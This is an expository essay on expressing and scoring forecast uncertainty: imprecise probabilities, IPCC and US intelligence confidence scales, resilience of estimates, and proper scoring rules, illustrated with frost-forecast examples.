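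| Ignorance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Conditional necessity of the outcome | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

The scorecard separates mistakes that a single score would merge. The forecaster in the last column was wrong and had admitted little doubt, while the one in the middle column had left some room for the outcome. Any two of the first three numbers determine the other, so the scorecard really contains four pieces of information. It also treats the categories as unordered. When "high" occurs, a forecaster who clearly favoured "none" does no worse than one who clearly favoured "moderate", if both gave "high" the same possibility and their forecasts were equally diffuse.

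Lawson demonstrates the scorecard on 800 synthetic days. A program drew each day's category, chose a forecast that was right 82% of the time on quiet days and 18% of the time on the most dangerous ones, and then drew an ignorance level that averaged 0.06 for quiet days and 0.52 for the most dangerous. The program therefore built in both the worse forecasts and the higher ignorance on the rare days. The ignorance number is worth publishing only if real forecasters also admit more ignorance when they are about to be wrong. Lawson suggests checking this by comparing support margins for forecasts with high and low ignorance. If the margins are no different, nothing is lost by rescaling the ignorance away.

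### The probability of a big surprise

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses the term Big Surprise for cases where something the models cannot imitate turns out to matter, such as the 2007–8 banking collapse, which economic models without a financial sector could not produce. In *Pragmatic Bayes*, Smith calls a probability forecast incomplete unless it comes with the forecaster's own probability of a big surprise, the chance that people will later see the forecasting method as untenable.

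Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance of frost if the model holds and a 10% chance that the model will fail tonight. The model has a 90% chance of holding, so this case contributes 18 percentage points to the overall chance of frost. If the model fails, the chance of frost could be anything from 0% to 100%, which adds between 0 and 10 points. The overall chance is therefore between 18% and 28%. A grower who covers the crop only when the chance of frost reaches 30% can leave it uncovered, even at the top of this range.

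| Chance that the model fails | Overall chance of frost | Choice at a threshold of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Do not protect |
| 10% | 18–28% | Do not protect |
| 20% | 16–36% | Unsettled |
| 50% | 10–60% | Unsettled |

The choice becomes unsettled when the chance of failure passes 12.5%. The user can then apply a cautious rule or fall back on something other than the model. For example, if frost comes on one winter night in thirty and the grower uses that rate for nights when the model fails, the 20% row gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 3.3%, or about 17%. Allowing for failure lowers the forecast here because the grower treats those nights as ordinary winter nights, which are usually mild.

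Climate scientists have already published something like this. Thompson and Smith point to the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which experts judged that the average global temperature in 2100 has only about a two-thirds chance of falling within the models' central 90% range. The chance of a temperature outside that range is therefore 10% according to the models but about 33% according to the experts. If the extra chance splits evenly between the high and low ends, the risk of a temperature above the range rises from 5% to about 17%. The experts did not say how it splits, so a planner concerned only with high temperatures would need to ask them.

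The chance of failure usually grows with lead time, and *Predictability and Understanding of Our Climate Risk* recommends stating it separately for each lead time. In Frigg and colleagues' fish pond example, the scientist's probabilities were seriously misleading in almost half of the cases at eight weeks. An accurate chance of failure for that lead time would therefore have been close to 50%, and the forecast would have been nearly useless.

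Forecasters who often repeat the same task can estimate the figure from past failures and look for signs of trouble on the day. A tool that Smith built for energy traders showed a purple light when its inputs were badly inconsistent with past data. The light came on once in training, almost certainly because someone had typed 21 degrees instead of 12. For one-off questions such as the climate in 2100, there is no record of failures, so the figure is an expert's judgement.

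The figure matters most for very unlikely events. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic behind it are right. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that the safety assessment is flawed is far larger and largely determines the upper bound on the risk. If that chance is one in a million, the upper bound is about one in a million, however small the calculated probability.

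That figure is an upper limit on the probability, not an estimate of it. A flawed safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, and a user who treats the limit as the probability will spend far too much on remote dangers. Some tiny probabilities are also well founded. *Probing the Improbable* accepts that people can calculate the chance of winning a lottery, which is often below one in a million, because they understand how the draw works.

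### Comparison with belief functions

The statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed an older format, belief functions, in the 1960s and 1970s. The forecaster divides a total weight of one among single outcomes and sets of outcomes. The first frost forecaster could put 0.05 on frost, 0.55 on a mild night and 0.40 on "frost or mild", which favours neither. The belief in frost is the 0.05 committed to it, and its plausibility is 0.45, which includes the weight that might belong to it. A 20% forecast with a 10% chance of model failure fits this format exactly, with weights of 0.18, 0.72 and 0.10. So do prices of 22 and 88 cents, with weights of 0.12, 0.78 and 0.10, though the last weight then comes from the forecaster's need to break even. Lawson says that possibilistic ignorance has no direct counterpart among belief functions, because it measures gaps in what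 a system covers and not conflict in the evidence. A user who sees 0.25 left over will find it hard to tell which kind of doubt it is. To bet with belief functions, people often split the uncommitted weight evenly, which here would put frost at 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. Lawson objects that this hides the doubt. It also discards the three models' information about the average.

### Sure losses

The best-known argument for making probabilities add up to one is the Dutch book. As *The Material Theory of Induction* describes it, the argument treats the bets people accept as evidence of what they believe. Someone can offer people a set of bets that is certain to lose them money if, and only if, their beliefs break the rules of probability. For example, someone who will pay 22 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is frost, and 88 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't, can be sold both for $1.10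 and will collect exactly $1.

But the Dutch book does not refute odds forecasts as a way to quote prices, because a forecaster who issues these prices is selling the tickets. A customer who buys both loses 10 cents to the forecaster. The argument works only if people must buy and sell at the same price, an assumption that defenders of separate buying and selling prices reject. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, likewise hold that experts who know that their probability could easily change may rationally refuse to bet on it.

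Users who act on each price separately can lose money unnecessarily. Suppose a company owns an orchard that loses 100 if frost comes and a winery that loses 100 if it does not. The company loses 100 either way, so it faces no risk from the weather. If each manager insures separately, they will pay 22 and 88, and the company will lose 110 for certain. With one probability for frost, the two policies would cost 100 in total and leave the company no worse off.

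Possibilities are riskier to use as betting prices, because their total can fall below one. If a forecaster gives one storm category a possibility of 0.4 and the others zero, a customer can buy a ticket on every category for 40 cents in total and is sure to collect $1. Lawson does not offer possibilities as betting prices, and converting them to probabilities prevents this loss, but the user then has only the converted numbers to act on.

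### Whether ordinary probability can do the same job

Users have to learn something new with all three formats. Lawson accepts that possibility theory is unfamiliar in many fields, and thinks the extra numbers are worth having only if someone explains them in prose everyone can read. Many people already misread a 30% chance of rain, and a possibility of 0.75 looks just like a probability of 75%. Prices are more familiar, but people who know them from bookmakers will mistake the excess for profit.

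Forecasters could avoid much of this by adding an outcome for "none of the above". The frost forecaster whose model has a 10% chance of failing could publish 18% for frost, 72% for a mild night and 10% for "the model does not apply". These are ordinary probabilities that add up to one, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Lawson's conversion does nearly the same with its "unsure" outcome.

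For some questions, this is a complete solution. If a forecaster lists the three companies most likely to win a contract, a fourth may win it, so "none of the above" can turn out right or wrong like any other outcome. But "unsure" can never be the outcome, because a storm day always ends up in one of the six categories. Lawson's conversion therefore always counts the weight on "unsure" as wrong, and the framework leaves open how to judge admitted ignorance.

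If the frost model fails, the night will still be either frosty or mild. The grower needs to know how the 10% divides between the two, but the forecaster does not know this. A follower of Savage would insist on some division, perhaps based on how often frost occurs in winter, and would end with a single probability. That is the best course if the forecaster has a reason for the division. If not, a grower can work out the range of 18% to 28% from the three published figures without learning a new theory. Relaxing the rule about sums would not narrow that range, because the forecaster would still not know what happens when the model fails.

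## Confidence levels and statements of how far a probability might move

A forecaster can keep a single probability, such as 20%, and add a statement about it. This can be a confidence level, which rates in words how well founded the probability is, or an estimate of how far the probability would move with more research. Both formats still provide the single probability that the cost-loss rule requires. Climate scientists and intelligence agencies already use confidence levels in reports that governments rely on.

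### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses a likelihood scale for the probability of an outcome and a confidence scale for how well supported a finding is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how to use both scales.

To choose a confidence level, the authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high, and use the two ratings to choose one of five levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence increases with evidence and agreement, but authors may assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. If the evidence is limited and the agreement low, they report only those two ratings.

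Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a confidence level "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Authors may leave it out when they give a likelihood with high or very high confidence, so readers can assume at least high confidence when a likelihood has no confidence level beside it.

The IPCC kept this approach in its sixth assessment report, which estimated how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C. The report rated warming between 2.5 and 4°C likely and warming between 2 and 5°C very likely, but with only medium confidence in the 5°C limit. A planner worried about extreme warming can therefore see that the 5°C limit, the figure that matters most to them, is less well supported.

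### The American intelligence scale

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, fixes seven terms for likelihood, each with an approved synonym, such as "probable" for "likely". The IPCC's scale also has seven main terms, but the ranges differ:

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
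|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The ranges used by American intelligence analysts meet only at their ends. A 60% chance is "likely" on the American scale but not on the IPCC's.

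The directive doesn't define levels of confidence. It lets analysts base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. It also forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Later amendments on training and complaint handling left both rules in place.

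With these scales, both forecasters might write "Frost is unlikely." The one with three conflicting models could add "We have low confidence in this judgment," and the one with the long record "We have high confidence in this judgment." The grower can tell the two forecasts apart, but no longer sees the 20% estimate. "Unlikely" means 0–33% on one scale and 20–45% on the other, and both ranges include the grower's threshold of 30%. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer a full distribution or a numerical range when there is enough information for one.

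### How the two scales get mixed up

In everyday English, "high confidence that it will freeze" sounds like "it will very probably freeze". The IPCC's 2007 assessment encouraged this reading by defining "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) also describes how, in that assessment, one working group mainly used likelihood, another combined likelihood with confidence, and the third rated only evidence and agreement. The 2010 guidance removed the numbers from the confidence scale and gave all three groups the same system.

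American agencies have had the same trouble. A 2002 intelligence estimate judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that this could have meant either that the claim had a 90% chance of being true or that the chance was about 60% and most analysts agreed on it. There was little discussion at the time of which reading was right.

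The ban on combining a confidence level and a probability in one sentence addresses a common confusion between them. Researchers at the National Intelligence University describe the same confusion in questions from senior readers of intelligence reports. The IPCC, by contrast, often puts "likely" and "medium confidence" side by side. Separate sentences make the two scales harder to merge, but they don't explain what a confidence level means. The researchers found that criteria for setting the levels all put the quality of sources first, and that some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

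Authors can also report higher confidence by giving a wider probability range. Suppose the forecaster with three models is fairly sure that the chance of frost is below 33%, and very sure that it is below 50%. "Below 33% (medium confidence)" and "below 50% (high confidence)" are both correct. A reader who compares only the confidence levels will think the vaguer forecast is better, because interpreting a confidence level depends on the exact claim it applies to.

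### What readers make of the likelihood terms

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested how the public interprets the IPCC's terms for probability. The first of these studies, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, by Budescu, Broomell and Por, found that American readers misread the terms. Readers tend to take "very likely" to mean 65–75%, but the IPCC means 90% or more.

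*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, with people again reading the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. According to a summary in FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, the study covered about 10,000 people, of whom 27% interpreted the phrases as the IPCC does. Adding the numerical ranges to the text raised the figure to 40%, so most people still missed the intended meaning.

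Budescu (2016) recommended to the IPCC that authors always print a numerical range beside the word and narrow it when the evidence allows. If "likely" covers 60–85% by default, an author could write "likely (65–75%)". This would matter to the grower, because "unlikely (15–25%)" lies wholly below the 30% threshold and the default range for "unlikely" does not. The word itself may cause trouble even when the number is clear. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) object in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* to negative terms such as "unlikely", which the IPCC uses for all its low probabilities.

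These experiments are about likelihood. They don't show whether people understand a confidence level or would act on it.

### Whether decision makers use confidence separately

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that "confidence" mixes three things a decision maker might want to know:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the estimate rests on facts about the case and not on prior assumptions.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how much informed people could disagree about the probability.
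- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the estimate would change with further study.

A judgment can have a high probability and still be given low confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But he could not find the other parts of such a programme, so he gave the judgment low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy of striking first required good evidence of an imminent threat. Little would be lost by further study, since the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon.

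To test whether officials respond to each element, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College, a US school for mid-career officers and officials. Everyone read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel. In the rescue scenario, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a compound. Three further statements appeared in random order and varied independently: whether the analysts had little or a large amount of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed minimally or significantly, and whether or not they thought more investigation could substantially change their assessment.

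The participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public. The probability and the three elements of confidence each had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. All of them significantly affected approval except the reliability of the evidence, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

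The ratings for gathering more information show how two of the elements work together:

| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants wanted to wait when further study was likely to help, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When study was unlikely to help, they were still reluctant to act if the analysts disagreed. That reluctance is harder to justify, because waiting would not have settled the disagreement.

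In a second survey, 1,000 people recruited online each gave probabilities for ten political events and rated their confidence in the three senses. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. On whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, they rated the evidence as unusually reliable and their estimates as unlikely to change, but thought reasonable people could disagree.

People can therefore distinguish confidence from probability when told what confidence consists of. The officials never saw the phrase "moderate confidence", so the result is evidence for replacing the label with plain statements, not for the label as agencies use it. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the officials' responses to the information don't show that it helped them make better decisions.

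### How far the estimate could move

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the idea of responsiveness in 1977, calling it resiliency. A probability is resilient if it stays much the same when you take further facts into account. To measure this, Skyrms listed the facts you might learn, found the largest change that any of them would cause, and subtracted it from one. For the first frost forecaster, learning which model is right could move the 20% to 5%, 10% or 45%. The largest change is 25 points, so the resiliency is 0.75. As with Pearl's bell, the list must leave out facts that reveal the outcome, or no forecast would be resilient.

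Writers on forecasting now use "resilience" less formally. The EA Forum's *Credal resilience* defines a belief as more resilient the less you expect it to change in response to new evidence. A forecaster can state this expectation along with the probability. If a grower asks in April about the chance of frost in the week when the trees blossom, the forecaster might answer, "20%, and I expect to be between 10% and 35% after a week's research."

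The range describes the forecaster's own future estimate, and the forecaster needs to state how likely the new estimate is to fall inside it, such as 80%. The possible new estimates must also average to the current estimate of 20%, since a forecaster who expected them to average 25% should say 25% now. For example, research might have a 60% chance of lowering the estimate to 10% and a 40% chance of raising it to 35%, and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 35 = 20.

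A grower who must decide today uses the 20% and ignores the rest. A grower who can wait a week for the research can use the rest to calculate what the research is worth. If protection costs 30 and the potential loss is 100, leaving the trees uncovered costs 20 on average. After the research, the grower would leave them uncovered at 10% and protect them at 35%, for an average cost of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18. The research is therefore worth 2. If protection cost 40, no result in the range would change the decision, so the research would be worth nothing.

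President Barack Obama's decision to raid Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011 depended on a judgment about how far new evidence might move a probability. One CIA official put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95% and another at 60%. When officials first raised the possibility in autumn 2010, Obama asked them to look for more evidence. By spring they had run out of practical ways to find it, and each week of waiting raised the risk that the occupants would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed was responsiveness, meaning how much the estimates might shift with new information. They also note that analysts were more certain, and agreed more, about the Syrian reactor that President George W. Bush chose not to attack.

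A resilient probability can still be poorly supported. The chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 rests largely on speculation, but a month's study would probably not change an analyst's figure much. The frost forecaster's figure would not change much either if nobody could find out in time which model was right. The forecaster could then truthfully say "20%, and I don't expect it to move", but the grower facing two nights would still have a 7.2% chance of losing both crops, not 4%. The format therefore helps people decide whether to wait for more information, but it is poor at showing which errors will repeat.

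### Lewis's case for precise numbers

Gregory Lewis argued for such statements in 2020, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, a post on a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. He mainly objected to rounding a doubtful estimate, or turning it into words, to avoid sounding too sure. If your best guess is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, he thinks you should say 12% and add that another five hours' work would probably move it by about 6 points.

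Rounding 12% to 10% is an error of a sixth, which carries through every later calculation that multiplies by the figure. "Roughly 10%" also leaves unclear whether 30% is still possible. Lewis cites research on forecasting tournaments in which even mediocre forecasters' Brier scores got worse when the researchers rounded their forecasts into seven categories, the number used in both official scales above. Typical forecasters' scores worsened by only about 1%. The best forecasters also lost accuracy from rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points, but not measurably from rounding to the nearest 5.

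If a decision depends on whether a probability is 10% or 12%, Lewis argues for working on the estimate rather than discarding it. If more work is impossible, the unrounded number is still a slightly better guide than the rounded one.

The argument is also a reason not to publish an interval alone. The grower with a threshold of 30% cannot decide what to do from "between 10% and 35%", but can decide for today from "20%, and it may move to between 10% and 35%".

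Defenders of ranges have two good replies. One is that many people will hear "12%" as a sign of expertise and forget the qualification, and a range may be the shortest honest way to prevent this. Lewis answers that listeners will fix on whatever number they hear, so it may as well be the most accurate one, though he accepts that precision is not always worth the extra words.

The other reply is that some forecasters have no weights they can defend, so they have no best guess. Adding a statement about resilience does not solve this, because the possible future estimates need weights too. Lewis's format suits a forecaster who has a best guess but hesitates to publish it.

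### Wider sets for higher stakes

A user still needs to know what to do with "medium confidence". Many rules for making decisions with several probabilities require a numerical weight on each, but confidence levels only rank claims from less to more secure. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, recommend a rule that Brian Hill published in 2013 and that needs only the ranking.

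The forecaster starts with the probabilities that best fit the evidence and puts wider and wider sets around them. The wider the set, the more confident the forecaster is that it contains the right probability. The first frost forecaster might find equal weights most credible, be fairly sure that the 45% model deserves between a fifth and a half of the weight, and be unwilling to rule out any weights with high confidence. If the other two models share the rest equally in the first two cases, the sets are:

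| Confidence | Chance of frost |
|---|---|
| Low | 20% |
| Medium | 15–26% |
| High | 5–45% |

The user then decides how much confidence the decision requires. When there is more to lose, the user chooses a higher confidence level, which gives a wider set of probabilities. The user can apply a cautious rule to that set, such as judging each option by its worst case.

Suppose a gardener can spend $3 to protect plants worth $10, and a fruit company can spend $300,000 to protect a crop worth $1 million. Both have a threshold of 30%. The gardener accepts medium confidence. The worst case is then a 26% chance of frost and an average loss of $2.60, so the gardener leaves the plants uncovered. The company wants high confidence. Its worst case is a 45% chance and an average loss of $450,000, so it pays for protection. With the long-record forecast, whose sets all stay close to 20%, neither would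 pay.

Expected utility and the ordinary worst-case rule treat these two users alike if one's utilities are a scaled-up copy of the other's. Bradley and colleagues think the two should be treated differently, and compare building a nuclear plant near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket. Both involve a small, imprecise chance of a bad outcome, but only the plant seems to call for a well-supported probability. The confidence-based rule also divides the work sensibly, because the forecaster supplies the sets, which depend on evidence, and the user decides how cautious to be.

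Like any cautious rule, it has a cost. If equal weights are well founded, the company pays $300,000 to avoid an average loss of $200,000. The answer can also depend on how the user groups decisions. A landlord with 100,000 gardens like the one above would leave each uncovered when deciding one at a time, but would face the company's choice when deciding for all of them together. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to add up all the losses that one frost could cause.

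The rule implies that forecasters should answer the same question at more than one level of confidence. Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC had done so. The IPCC reported, with medium confidence, a chance of at most 10% that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by more than 6°C. It could also have reported a higher limit, perhaps 20%, with high confidence. Forecasters who report only one level in effect choose how cautious their readers should be.

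*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of this proposal, doubts that climate scientists could build the sets. The published probability curves for warming mostly rest on one line of evidence each, such as ancient climates or recent temperatures, so none represents anyone's full belief, and ranking them would be meaningless. Curves that combined all the evidence would differ mainly in their assumptions, which nobody has a principled way to rank. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that their proposal does not depend on any one procedure for producing the levels, and that the sixth assessment report used a version of the procedure under attack. They attribute the opposition to an excessive attachment to single probabilities. This is a good defence of trading precision for confidence, but Bradley and colleagues had already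 conceded in 2017 that there is no common standard for "high confidence". Without one, two teams may mean different things by the term, and a user cannot match a level to the stakes with much accuracy.

Hill's rule is also relevant to a dispute about what to do with low-confidence findings. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025) propose that planners adapting to climate change should act on a scientific claim only after it passes a threshold of confidence, because acting early on a new result can lead to bad investments and sudden reversals. *Responses to Community Comments*, which replies to researchers who objected, accepts planning for unlikely processes that scientists understand reasonably well, but not for those they understand too poorly to project. Under Hill's rule, by contrast, a fruit company with $1 million at stake should ignore the 45% model only if the forecaster can rule it out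 with high confidence. If the company dropped the model because few experts trusted it, it would be relying on the narrower range, in which it has less confidence.

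## Whether richer forecasts can be scored

Users of any forecast format need a way to check whether the forecaster uses it well. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score do this for single probabilities. Critics object that the richer formats have no equivalent, so a forecaster could widen every interval to avoid being wrong, or narrow it to look expert, without penalty.

The objection is mostly right for events that happen only once. The ways around it require the user to pay the forecaster by an unusual scheme, observe several outcomes with the same probability, or judge forecasts in large groups.

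### How the Brier score encourages honesty

A forecaster who believes that the chance of frost is p, and reports q, expects a Brier penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), so she minimizes the expected penalty by reporting her honest belief, q = p, which makes (q − p)² zero. For a belief of 20%, the expected penalty is 0.16 plus the squared distance between the report and 20%.

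A rule like this is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Under a rule that is merely proper, no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, but some may do equally well. For example, a rule that gave every forecaster the same penalty whatever they reported would be proper, but it would give nobody a reason to be honest.

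Under the Brier score, the forecaster with three models and the one with the long record both do best by reporting 20%. A service that also wants to know how far the models' forecasts differ needs a scoring rule for a richer report.

### Why intervals have no strictly proper rule

Suppose a service wants to score the forecast "between 5% and 45%". It could apply the Brier score to the value in the interval closest to the outcome, which is 45% if frost comes and 5% if it does not. A forecaster who says "0% to 100%" every night would then always get a perfect score.

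The service could add a penalty for width. If the penalty is 0.1 times the width, a forecaster who is certain that the chance of frost is exactly 20% does best by reporting 6% to 75%. If it is 0.32 times the width or more, the same forecaster does best by reporting 20% with no width. The forecaster with three equally credible models expects the same total penalty for any given report, and so would give the same reports. The width of the interval therefore depends on the size of the width penalty, not on the forecaster's doubt.

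Another simple rule is to score a range by its midpoint. The philosophers Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, point out that a forecast of 0% to 100% would then always get the same score as a forecast of 50%.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that a scoring rule for interval forecasts cannot be strictly proper if the score is a single number and a small change in the interval makes only a small change in the score.

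The reason is that an interval has two ends. A rule for frost forecasts gives each interval one penalty for a frosty night and another for a mild night. If two intervals had the same mild-night penalty, the one with the lower frosty-night penalty would be at least as good whatever the weather, so a forecaster who believed the other would have no reason to report it. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every interval a different mild-night penalty.

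The interval 5–45% can be changed to 10–60% by raising the lower bound first, which passes through 10–45%, or by raising the upper bound first, which passes through 5–60%. If the mild-night penalty changes continuously, it takes every value between its starting and final values along both routes. Some interval on one route must then have the same mild-night penalty as a different interval on the other, which a strictly proper rule forbids. Single probabilities avoid this problem because there is only one way to get from 20% to 30% without doubling back.

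Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that allowing infinite penalties would not help, and that a rule with jumps would have to jump almost everywhere. Their result also covers some other formats, including belief functions. They then relax the requirement so that an honest report only has to be one of the best options, and add a few conditions that any sensible score should meet, such as giving a better score to an interval that lies wholly closer to the truth than another. Every rule that meets these conditions amounts to choosing one probability inside each interval and scoring that, so a forecaster could report the chosen probability instead and get the same score.

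People use intervals to show the quality of their evidence, which is different from accuracy, so Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler do not conclude that intervals are a mistake. In their example, a historian knows that the American president Chester Arthur wore mutton chops. Someone else believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president wore them. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but the historian's evidence is far better.

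The philosopher James Joyce, who defends sets of probabilities, denies that a single number can always measure how accurate a set is. One alternative is to let the score be a range as well. On a mild night, a forecast of 5% to 45% gets Brier penalties from 0.0025 to 0.2025. A forecast of 20% gets a penalty of 0.04, which lies inside that range, so the service still could not tell which forecaster did better.

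### Paying the forecaster from the user's results

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute these failures to indecision. Suppose a forecaster has three models but no weights for them, and is choosing between reporting 10% and 40%. The 10% report has the better expected Brier score under two models but the worse one under the third, so the forecaster cannot choose. Singh and colleagues show that if an honest report must have at least as good an expected score as any other report under every probability in the set, the scoring rule must give all reports the same score.

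Their solution is for the user to tell the forecaster, before the forecast, their method for combining the set of probabilities, such as averaging or taking the worst case. After the forecast, the user takes the best action under that method, and the forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the user's result. The forecaster applies the user's method to their own set of probabilities, which removes the indecision.

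Under this scheme, a forecaster can never do better than by reporting honestly, but other reports may do equally well. A grower who follows the worst-case rule acts only on the upper bound, so a forecaster who believes 5–45% can say "45%" and receive the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that this weakness remains for every method of combining the probabilities that respects unanimity, meaning the user prefers one action to another whenever all the probabilities in the set favour it.

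To get honest intervals, the user has to pick the method at random after receiving the forecast, and the forecaster must know only how likely each method is.

For example, the user could draw a fraction between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and move that far from the lower bound to the upper bound. If the fraction is a quarter, 5–45% becomes 15%. The user then applies the Brier score to the result. The table shows what a forecaster who believes 5–45% expects to pay for each report, above the penalty for an honest one:

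| Report | Extra expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 5–45% | 0 |
| 20–30% | 0.008 |
| 25% | 0.013 |
| 45% | 0.053 |
| 0–100% | 0.093 |

Any dishonest report, including the evasive 0–100%, leaves the forecaster worse off. Singh and colleagues prove that this holds generally if every possible weighting has some chance of being selected and the user's best action is different for each probability. A grower who can only protect the crop or leave it fails the second condition, because every probability below 30% leads to the same choice. The Brier score meets it, because the best number to submit is different for each probability.

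The calculation assumes that the forecaster uses the same random fraction to judge their own prospects. A forecaster who thinks the three frost models equally credible would not, because they expect frost on 20% of such nights. For them, reporting 5–45% carries an expected penalty 0.016 higher than reporting 20%. The scheme therefore encourages honest intervals only from forecasters who assign no weights to the models and accept the user's random choice of a probability within the interval. It also treats any two sets that span the same range as the same forecast, so the forecaster has no reason to mention the 10% model.

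### Why one outcome reveals only the average

No scoring rule for second-order distributions can be strictly proper. Any such rule gives each report one penalty if there is frost and another if the night is mild. The expected penalty for a report is the forecaster's average probability of frost times the frost penalty, plus the remaining probability times the mild-night penalty, so it depends on the forecaster's distribution only through that average. Both frost forecasters have an average of 20%, so the same report is best for both, and no rule can make one strictly prefer to report three models and the other strictly prefer to report a single 20%.

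Machine-learning researchers have nevertheless tried to train models to produce second-order distributions by minimising a loss, which is a penalty of this kind. One approach averages the Brier score over the reported distribution. For the three frost models, the expected loss is then 0.16 plus the variance of 0.032, or 0.192. A model that reports 20% with no spread has an expected loss of only 0.16, so training favours reports that appear certain. To counteract this, researchers add a penalty for departing from a flat distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The spread then depends on the size of the added penalty, just as the width of the interval depended on the charge.

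Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a loss that avoids the problem, both for categories and for quantities such as temperature, and concluded that there seems to be none. Their theorem covers two types of loss. Under the first, a forecast gets a lower loss exactly when it gives the actual outcome a higher average probability. Under the second, a forecast can get a lower loss even if it gives the outcome a lower average probability. According to the theorem, neither type can be even weakly proper. This is too strong for the first type, which includes the Brier score of the average probability. That score is weakly proper, because honesty is one of the best policies under it. The conclusion that no loss makes honesty the only best policy still holds.

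Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between forecast and data. The forecast is about probabilities, but only outcomes can be observed. They infer that learning a second-order distribution has to start from a prior, the belief held before the data arrive. Second-order distributions can still be useful, since a forecaster who starts with a reasonable prior and counts frosts will get a reasonable curve. But a user cannot confirm the curve's width from one night's weather.

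### Several outcomes with the same probability

A user can learn about the spread if the same unknown probability produces more than one outcome. Suppose the same one of the three frost models is right on two nights, and the nights are otherwise independent. The two frost forecasters then give different chances of zero, one and two frosts, as the earlier two-night table showed. A service can add up the Brier scores for these three totals, which is an ordinary proper scoring rule. The three-model forecaster would expect a penalty about 0.006 higher for copying the long-record figures. This incentive to report the three-model figures is small, but it comes entirely from the spread, since both forecasters expect 0.4 frosts.

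*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* builds a test of calibration on the same idea. In its example of doctors and scans, one opinion per scan cannot show whether the doctors are split on each scan or unanimous. Two independent opinions per scan can, because half of the pairs will disagree if doctors are evenly split on every scan, and none will if they are always unanimous.

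A forecaster is higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases that received the same second-order forecast, the true probabilities are distributed exactly as the forecast describes. For example, among nights with the forecast "5%, 10% or 45%, equally likely", the true chance must be 5% on a third of them, 10% on another third and 45% on the rest.

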